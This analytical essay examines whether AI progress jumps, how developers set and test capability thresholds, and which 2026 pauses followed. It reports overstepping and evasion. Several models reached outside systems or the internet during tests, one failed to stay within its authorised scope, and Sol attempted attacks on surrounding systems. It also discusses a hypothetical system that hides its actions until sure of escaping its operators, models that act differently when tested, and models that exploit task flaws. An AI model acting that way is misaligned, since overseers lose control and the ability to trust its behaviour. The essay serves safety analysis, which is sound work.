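He also argued that the uselessness of chimpanzees tells us little about how a technology develops when people are working hard to improve it, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI companies optimise directly for usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly.

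Yudkowsky went through the essay with Christiano in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agreed that weaker systems would come first, but disagreed about whether those systems would have proportionate effects. Yudkowsky argued that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability, and that a system with 95 per cent of the ability need not have 95 per cent of the effect. He asked which earlier company had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. The first nuclear reactor did have an almost critical precursor, but it existed only an hour earlier.

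He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI out of most of the economy. In his main forecast, world output grows at an ordinary rate until the day AI kills everyone. If he is right, Christiano's test would give no warning. This is a serious weakness in using economic growth as an alarm, though it doesn't show that capabilities themselves would jump.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed Codex, a model for writing programs that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level of ability, and he expected further jumps. Christiano thought it was still useless. He predicted a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would eventually speed up programming a great deal. He thought the important question was whether the first version of a technology arrives before or after the point where it would be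 a very big deal, and that it usually arrives somewhat before.

### Fast progress can be smooth

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, which people often conflate. Progress is discontinuous if ability, or its rate of growth, suddenly jumps. It is fast but continuous if it follows one steep curve, such as one where each doubling takes less time than the last. Recursive self-improvement doesn't by itself imply a discontinuity. AI that helps a little with research should come before AI that helps a lot, so the pace would rise gradually. For self-improvement to cause a discontinuity, there must be a threshold below which it barely works and above which it works well.

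Christiano himself expects very fast change. In the 2021 exchange he imagined AI that makes all AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), without a jump anywhere. Hanson also expected economic growth to become a hundred or a thousand times faster, over a transition of several years. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

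The word "slow" has misled many readers. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do any work that people do and its output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 100.

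| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But in year 2 AI adds little more to the economy than a good year of ordinary growth, and by year 6 it produces three times as much as all people together. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but not safe to ski down. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

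When progress is smooth, a developer choosing a stopping point can use the last model as a good guide to the next one. But smooth progress can also be fast, and then only a few months may separate a clearly acceptable model from a clearly unacceptable one. A safety buffer measured in capability still works in that case if the developer tests often enough, but a plan that needs two years of preparation does not.

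### How often other technologies have jumped

History gives a rough idea of how common sudden jumps in technology are. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions, so their overall progress was fairly continuous. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that two brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a bomb missing one essential part doesn't explode at all.

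Flight advanced suddenly because few people had been working on it, but that explanation hardly applies to AI, which is not a neglected field. People disagree about whether intelligence can work badly while it is incomplete, like a gun, or works only once it is complete, like a bomb.

AI Impacts made a much larger survey of historical technologies. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and counted a jump of ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity. Across nearly forty trends, it found ten events that clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at once, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. It also found many smaller or less certain jumps. The survey probably makes jumps look more common than they are, because its researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

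However, this definition is far too lenient for deciding when to stop training. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would be 17 doublings, or a time horizon more than 100,000 times as long. A new model with ten times the horizon of the last would be less than two years of progress at that rate. It would not count as a discontinuity in the survey, yet it could easily pass both a warning line and the capability threshold at once. Evidence that technologies rarely jump by ten years of progress therefore gives a developer little assurance that a sixfold buffer is enough.

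### The record of recent models

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of successive models. The table lists some leading models in order and shows how much the time horizon changed from each one to the next.

| Model and release | Time horizon at 50% success | Doublings since the model above | Months since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – |
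| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 4.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The last step is the largest surprise. At one doubling every four months, its 1.2 doublings should have taken nearly five months, but they took two and a half. In March 2026, METR corrected some of the earlier figures downward by up to 20 per cent, which could make the step as large as 1.5 doublings. Even so, the model was only about two to four months ahead of the trend. METR's margins of error are wider than that, so the step could have been an ordinary one that was overestimated.

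The pace of progress has changed more than any single step between models. METR put the doubling time at about 196 days over its full series from 2019, but at 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. People who still expect the older, slower trend can mistake this faster progress for a jump.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, also began rising faster in 2024, and its pace has been steady since. The score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, and Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. METR's November 2026 graph of Anthropic's models has a much steeper trend of 29 points a year. The two scales may not match, but the difference fits METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. That change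 is too recent to tell whether the whole industry will follow.

The exceptions are in narrower fields. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks how well models carry out cyberattacks without human help, and two models released in 2026 exceeded its trend. This is close to the evidence Hanson asked for, two large advances in a row, but it could also mean that the trend has become steeper. Only results from later models can show which happened, because progress would return to its earlier rate after a jump.

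Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more dramatically. This test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score it found was about 0.5 per cent. By 24 July the best score was 30 per cent, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent. The combined index rose at its usual rate in those months. A combined score can hide a very large gain in one kind of ability, just as a smooth loss curve can hide jumps in the many small skills that contribute to it.

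Some of that gain came from outside the models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it ran in software with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The lower figure, from the foundation's standard software, is the fair one to compare with earlier models' scores. But the 37-point gap is a warning to developers, because people who misuse a model will choose whatever software works best.

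The general trend therefore supports Christiano, and the results on particular tests give Yudkowsky some support. This is a problem for anyone setting a capability threshold, because most thresholds concern a particular ability, such as attacking computer networks, and the steady index gives little information about individual abilities.

### Smooth ability with a sudden effect

A third possibility is that a model's effect on the world jumps even though nothing about the model does. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that some part of every process is continuous and that the world can change abruptly anyway. Coding agents may be an example. Programmers have had AI assistants since 2021, and the assistants improved for years. In February 2025, many programmers still found the best agents only somewhat useful. By the time Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, people were handing over large parts of their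 work to agents. Most of this evidence is testimony, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole job after all. With p as the agent's chance of success, the average time is:

30 + 60 · (1 − p) minutes

Using the agent saves time only if p is above 50 per cent. At 45 per cent it wastes an average of three minutes on each job, and at 55 per cent it saves three. A sensible programmer therefore goes from never using the agent to always using it as p rises past 50 per cent.

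METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how long such a change takes. The figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope β of about 0.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, success on jobs of a given length then takes about three and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, but only four months to rise from 45 to 55 per cent. On four-hour tasks, the same slope gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a 30 per cent chance of success and Opus 4.5 about 54 per cent. The models improved no faster than the trend, but they passed the point where handing over the work becomes worthwhile.

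In this example, the number of programmers using the agent jumps, but the time it saves them rises gradually from zero. Jobs also differ in how long they take to check, so adoption across a whole industry would be spread out. A gradual rise in ability causes a sudden benefit or harm only if the benefit or harm itself depends on passing a threshold.

Gradual progress in a model's hacking ability can produce a jump in the harm it enables. The AI Security Institute tests models on a range, a simulated network built for attack exercises, where a complete break-in takes 32 steps. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a later one completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. The first model got halfway on average, but half a break-in may be worth only a few stolen passwords to an attacker, while a complete one gives him what he wanted. If the later model succeeded 30 per cent of the time against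 real networks, an attacker who tried five of them would have an 83 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

The reason is the same as in the multi-step calculation for a single training run. From the partial score, an average of 16 steps, a developer could infer that complete attacks might be close, but could not predict whether the next model would finish none of its attempts or a third of them.

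A more worrying version involves AI systems that choose when to act. Yudkowsky imagines one that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It would do nothing, because it would expect them to catch it. A slightly better system that is sure of hiding everything would act. A small change in ability would thus take behaviour from harmless to catastrophic, with no minor incidents beforehand as a warning. The argument needs a system that judges its own chances well, since an overconfident one would act too early and give itself away. The argument is also speculative, unlike the network test, which is a measurement.

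Effects can also seem sudden to people who did not see the progress leading up to them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether there would be enough warning before AI became dangerous. Cotra worries that companies will use their best systems almost entirely for further AI research. Their employees would see gradual change, while everyone else would encounter a much more capable system all at once. Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects effects outside the companies to build up over decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly. Both could be right about different uses, since slow adoption limits hospitals and banks much more than it limits criminals.

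### Why a smooth index is not enough, and what would change that

An index measures ability, and danger also depends on how strongly the harm responds to a change in ability. For small steps:

change in danger ≈ (danger added per point) × (points gained)

A steady trend of 15 points a year fixes only the second factor. The first factor could be close to zero for years and then become large as models learn to finish an attack or beat a particular defence. It also depends on the defences around the model. Two models five points apart could therefore be almost equally safe, or one could be far more dangerous than the other, and even an accurate index can't distinguish these cases.

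A smooth index is therefore poor evidence against a sudden rise in danger, though this doesn't show that one will happen. Three findings would count against a sudden rise. On a test like the 32-step range, successive models might finish 2 per cent of attempts, then 5, then 10, with similar gains in ability producing similar gains in success. Controlled trials in which people attempt a safe substitute for a dangerous task, with or without AI, might find that AI's help grows in step with the index. Real incidents might also grow gradually in size, with small harms occurring well before large ones. If all three held across several fields and many models, a developer could reasonably use the index as a rough measure of danger.

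There is too little evidence so far to tell whether there was a jump. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate is 7 per cent, the later model may have been only modestly better than the earlier one. More attempts, and results from the models in between, would show whether the success rate rose steeply.

Narayanan thinks that whether AI's effects arrive gradually is partly a matter of choice. If weak models spread first, people can build defences against small versions of a problem and strengthen them as models improve. A safeguard that prevents every small version may leave the world unprepared, so that the harm arrives all at once when the safeguard fails. This is a good argument for staged release when early harms are small and visible. It is weaker for biological weapons, because society can't safely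 practise on small attacks, and Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for pandemics.

He also thinks that if people got no warning, it would most likely be because they had not measured the right things. Cotra suggested looking at how much AI companies defer to their own systems, including whether they let AI lead teams, handle purchases and move large sums of money. Narayanan said rapid growth in such use would substantially change his views. In a related measure, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, though completing a task involves much less than running a team.

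Earlier in the conversation, Cotra asked what should happen if a first trial found that AI could already guide random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials than stop AI development, and he hopes earlier tests would prevent such a surprise. But he could see a case for some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep attackers from getting the ability. For the pause to come in time, somebody would have to run the trial before the model was widely available, even if it scored only slightly higher than the last model on every general index.

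## Can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic published capability thresholds in September 2023, shortly before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs. It hoped it would be clear when a model reached a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, however, it reported that preset thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it, because the science of testing models wasn't good enough.

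### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological or chemical weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick and easy biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because a novice also needs materials, practical skill and some idea of why an experiment has failed.

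Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass the quick tests, and so would half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger. If it passes, the chance of danger rises only to 33 per cent. Once nearly all harmless models pass too, a pass leaves the chance at about 20 per cent.

### A trial with novices

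A more direct method is to give people a safe laboratory task and measure how much AI helps them. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind in a wet laboratory, where people work with liquids and living cells, but says the results remain ambiguous.

In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core tasks, and 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference of one person in groups of about 76. When the researchers pooled the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

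The trial's results are therefore consistent with a model that slightly lowers a novice's chances of success and with one that more than doubles them. A larger trial would narrow the range. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

The models were also out of date by early 2026, when the leading models' time horizon for software work was more than three times as long as in August 2025. Anthropic makes the same complaint about laboratory studies, which take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Slow trials are therefore best for proving danger, because a danger found in one model probably applies to later models too, which are unlikely to be less helpful. A slow trial that finds no danger provides little assurance about the newest model,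 so quick tests are better for ruling danger out.

Later evidence may be more worrying. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

### Proving a crossing or ruling it out

A developer can wait to act until tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can act whenever tests fail to rule this out, as OpenAI has done. The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive. If the threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of success, it would fall within the trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could neither prove nor rule out that the model had crossed it. A developer following the first rule would then do nothing, while one following the second would add safeguards.

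If developers wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, they will stop late, because the model keeps improving while researchers collect evidence, and people may already be using it. Stopping whenever a crossing can't be ruled out leads to early and sometimes unnecessary stops, and leaves the developer with little evidence to convince others. Anthropic took precautions when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by other companies.

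The main example is from May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for the relevant models. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic says the cost to the company was reasonable, though Amodei admits that the classifiers also block legitimate work and that biologists joke about how restrictive they are. Precautions can also fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

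Safeguards like these are cheap enough to justify on weak evidence, but halting a training run is not. If p is the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, acting is worthwhile when:

p × (harm prevented) > cost of acting

Suppose the harm would be a loss of 100 units, adding classifiers a loss of 1, and halting training a loss of 30. If classifiers would prevent the whole harm, the developer should add them once the chance of harm passes 1 per cent. If only a halt would prevent it, the developer should halt training once the chance passes 30 per cent. Using one standard of proof for both decisions would mean adding classifiers too late or halting training too early.

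Ruling a danger out also becomes harder as models improve. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

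An outside reviewer may also disagree that the developer has ruled out the danger. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR's objection to the argument is not evidence that the risk was high.

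### What replaced the old rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. In February 2026, version 3.0 ended the commitment to meet that standard regardless of what competitors did, including the promise to pause even if they did not.

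Ambiguous tests were one of three reasons. The second was that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also makes the common objection that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

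The new policy separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. It also requires two kinds of document:

- **Frontier Safety Roadmaps** set public goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress on them but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports**, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review them in some circumstances.

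A goal about a company's own work is easier to check than a threshold. For example, Anthropic aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But meeting such goals doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough for the next model.

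In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs.

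The first promise resembles the surgical pause, because Anthropic would use its lead for safety work. It may rarely apply, because companies keep their best models to themselves for months and clear evidence about competitors is therefore hard to get. "Highly capable" also means that a model has crossed the threshold for AI research, so crossing only the biology threshold would not trigger either promise.

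Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate whom Amodei was answering, had listed the end of the old commitment among the decisions that made him doubt the company. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's description of its position is probably more honest than a promise it expected to break, but its thresholds are no longer stopping points. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

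### Drawing out what a model can do

A threshold concerns what somebody could make a model do, which may not show up in a test that uses particular instructions and tools. Trying to bring out these abilities is called elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. For example, if a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and its user can recognise a right answer, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 65 per cent.

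Better methods can also appear after the developer has finished testing. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools and further training on chosen examples. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, yet they typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains were measured on particular tests, and those from different techniques don't simply multiply. Even so, one fivefold gain would use up most of a sixfold safety buffer, and a twentyfold gain would far exceed it.

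Anthropic's buffer was weaker than its first policy suggested. The company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold distance, and that its methods couldn't predict such distances with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and removed the figure from its policy. It also replaced its rule of using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation with a requirement that testers match the effort they expected from potential attackers. The new standard is better in principle but harder for an outsider to check.

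Developers also have little time to explore each model, because a leading model is overtaken within a few months and researchers move on to its successor. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore holds only for methods known today. It may stop being true without any further training, so halting training would not stop the model's useful abilities from growing. A developer should retest old models when a major new technique appears, particularly if outsiders have copies of the weights. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a harmless result less reassuring.

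### Running out of hard tasks

A set of tests can't measure how capable a model is if the model passes nearly all of them. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but 31 is still a small number. Suppose a model attempts 31 tasks of about 16 hours each, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6. If it completes 26 of them, METR's formula gives a time horizon of roughly 250 hours. If it completes 28, the horizon is about 660 hours. Two more completed tasks would move the model from below the proposed two-month threshold of 334 hours to nearly twice that level.

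Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. The company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning the models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before.

Results also depend on how testers score each attempt, for instance when a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of solving it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, different scoring choices gave it time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The table compares these with a threshold of one month of human work, or 167 hours, assuming that horizons double every four months. It uses Opus 4.6's slope to estimate the success rate implied by each horizon.

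| Time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Implied success on 16-hour tasks | Distance from the one-month threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 45% | About 16 months below |
| 71 hours | 71% | About 5 months below |
| Over 270 hours | Over 84% | Already above |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap, more than four and a half doublings, is wider than any of the statistical intervals in the earlier calculation of crossing dates. Two of the values are far above the 16 hours that METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably. A developer that chose how to score the test after seeing these results could report almost any answer it wanted. It should therefore choose the scoring method beforehand and publish the values from the other methods too.

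### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research concerns a whole company's rate of progress, and Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI that fully automates entry-level AI research, with a separate, higher level for a dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–24 progress into one |
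| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer version of the same idea: doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling compared with both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace observed without it |

Under version 3.4, AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross the threshold. Anthropic illustrates a doubling with effective compute that grows ninefold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at twice the pace. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

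The distinction in version 3.1 matters because researchers can become far more productive without making progress much faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

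Both figures could be right. If a share u of the work gets no faster, such as waiting for experiments to run, and the rest becomes 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (u + (1 − u)/12)

This equals 1.9 when u is about 48 per cent. But the polls may also be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

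Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI performs. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of this work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area measured.

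This share is a useful sign of change, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, or smaller if the tasks it led were not limiting the pace of research. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

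The most direct measure is the change in models' scores on a capability index. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold value of 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. With results this uncertain, a developer's conclusion depends on whether it requires proof that it has reached the threshold or proof that it hasn't.

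### Why the answer comes late

Anthropic's threshold for self-improvement, like OpenAI's, depends on a change of pace that a company can confirm only after the fact. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on an index and the pace doubles to 30. After two months, the newest model is only 2.5 points above the old trend, a gap that one unusually good model could explain. After six months the gap is 7.5 points, and the company can be fairly sure that something has changed. By then its models have made a full year's progress at the old rate. The research behind those scores took place even earlier, before the company trained and tested the models.

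The estimates for Anthropic rose in this way. thezvi notes that the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in a later card. METR's figure reached 1.9 about six weeks after the first because it included newer, unreleased models. Anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

People with access to internal data still disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. No available measurement could distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models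 was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the evidence in METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic tried to avoid the delay by letting itself act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. On 10 November 2026, it announced in an amendment to its prospectus for a stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

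A forecast can give a much earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives his reply in full. Mother Jones reports that critics already doubted whether METR could be an effective check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. An early warning based on secret forecasts will therefore probably persuade few people outside the company. Anthropic found the same weakness in its biological precautions.

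Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious research on preventing theft. In the filing, Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

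## What has made developers stop so far

Preset thresholds played a small part in the pauses of 2026. Most followed an incident or the discovery of a weakness in the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up research, it didn't halt training. It had already postponed its next model for other reasons and had disclosed that delay two weeks earlier.

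The table lists the halts and delays known by the end of November. Several of OpenAI's overlap because in July and August it stopped different kinds of work for related reasons.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | Stated trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Internal use of Mythos Preview, then its general release | Abilities seen in testing, mainly in cybersecurity | 24 hours, then nine weeks | A review, then new filters |
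| June | Anthropic, under US export controls | Outside access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | At most three weeks | A new safeguard |
| July | OpenAI | Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | The Hugging Face incident | Varied by task | New security controls for each task |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident, and later Astra's abilities | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
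| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two reasons | At least ten days | New safety and security requirements |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra, and its release | Possible Critical level in cybersecurity | 27 days for the release | Safeguards suited to that level |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Models reached outside systems during tests | Several weeks | Unclear |
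| By mid-September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs after a search for escape routes |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Unclear |
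| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | Security and alignment below a new standard | At least six weeks | Meeting that standard |

### Astra and the Critical level

The Astra model is the only clear case in which a preset capability threshold interrupted work. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

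OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, so that staff could interrupt anything risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company told the White House it would delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

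The pause ended in stages. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests met the new requirements, but a significant number were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that safety and alignment work moved to the more secure environments first. On 28 August, the company restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

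By then the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While taking it, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

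The same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters were meant to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

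The rollout began on 3 September, with advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers. Eight days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was using so much computing capacity that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

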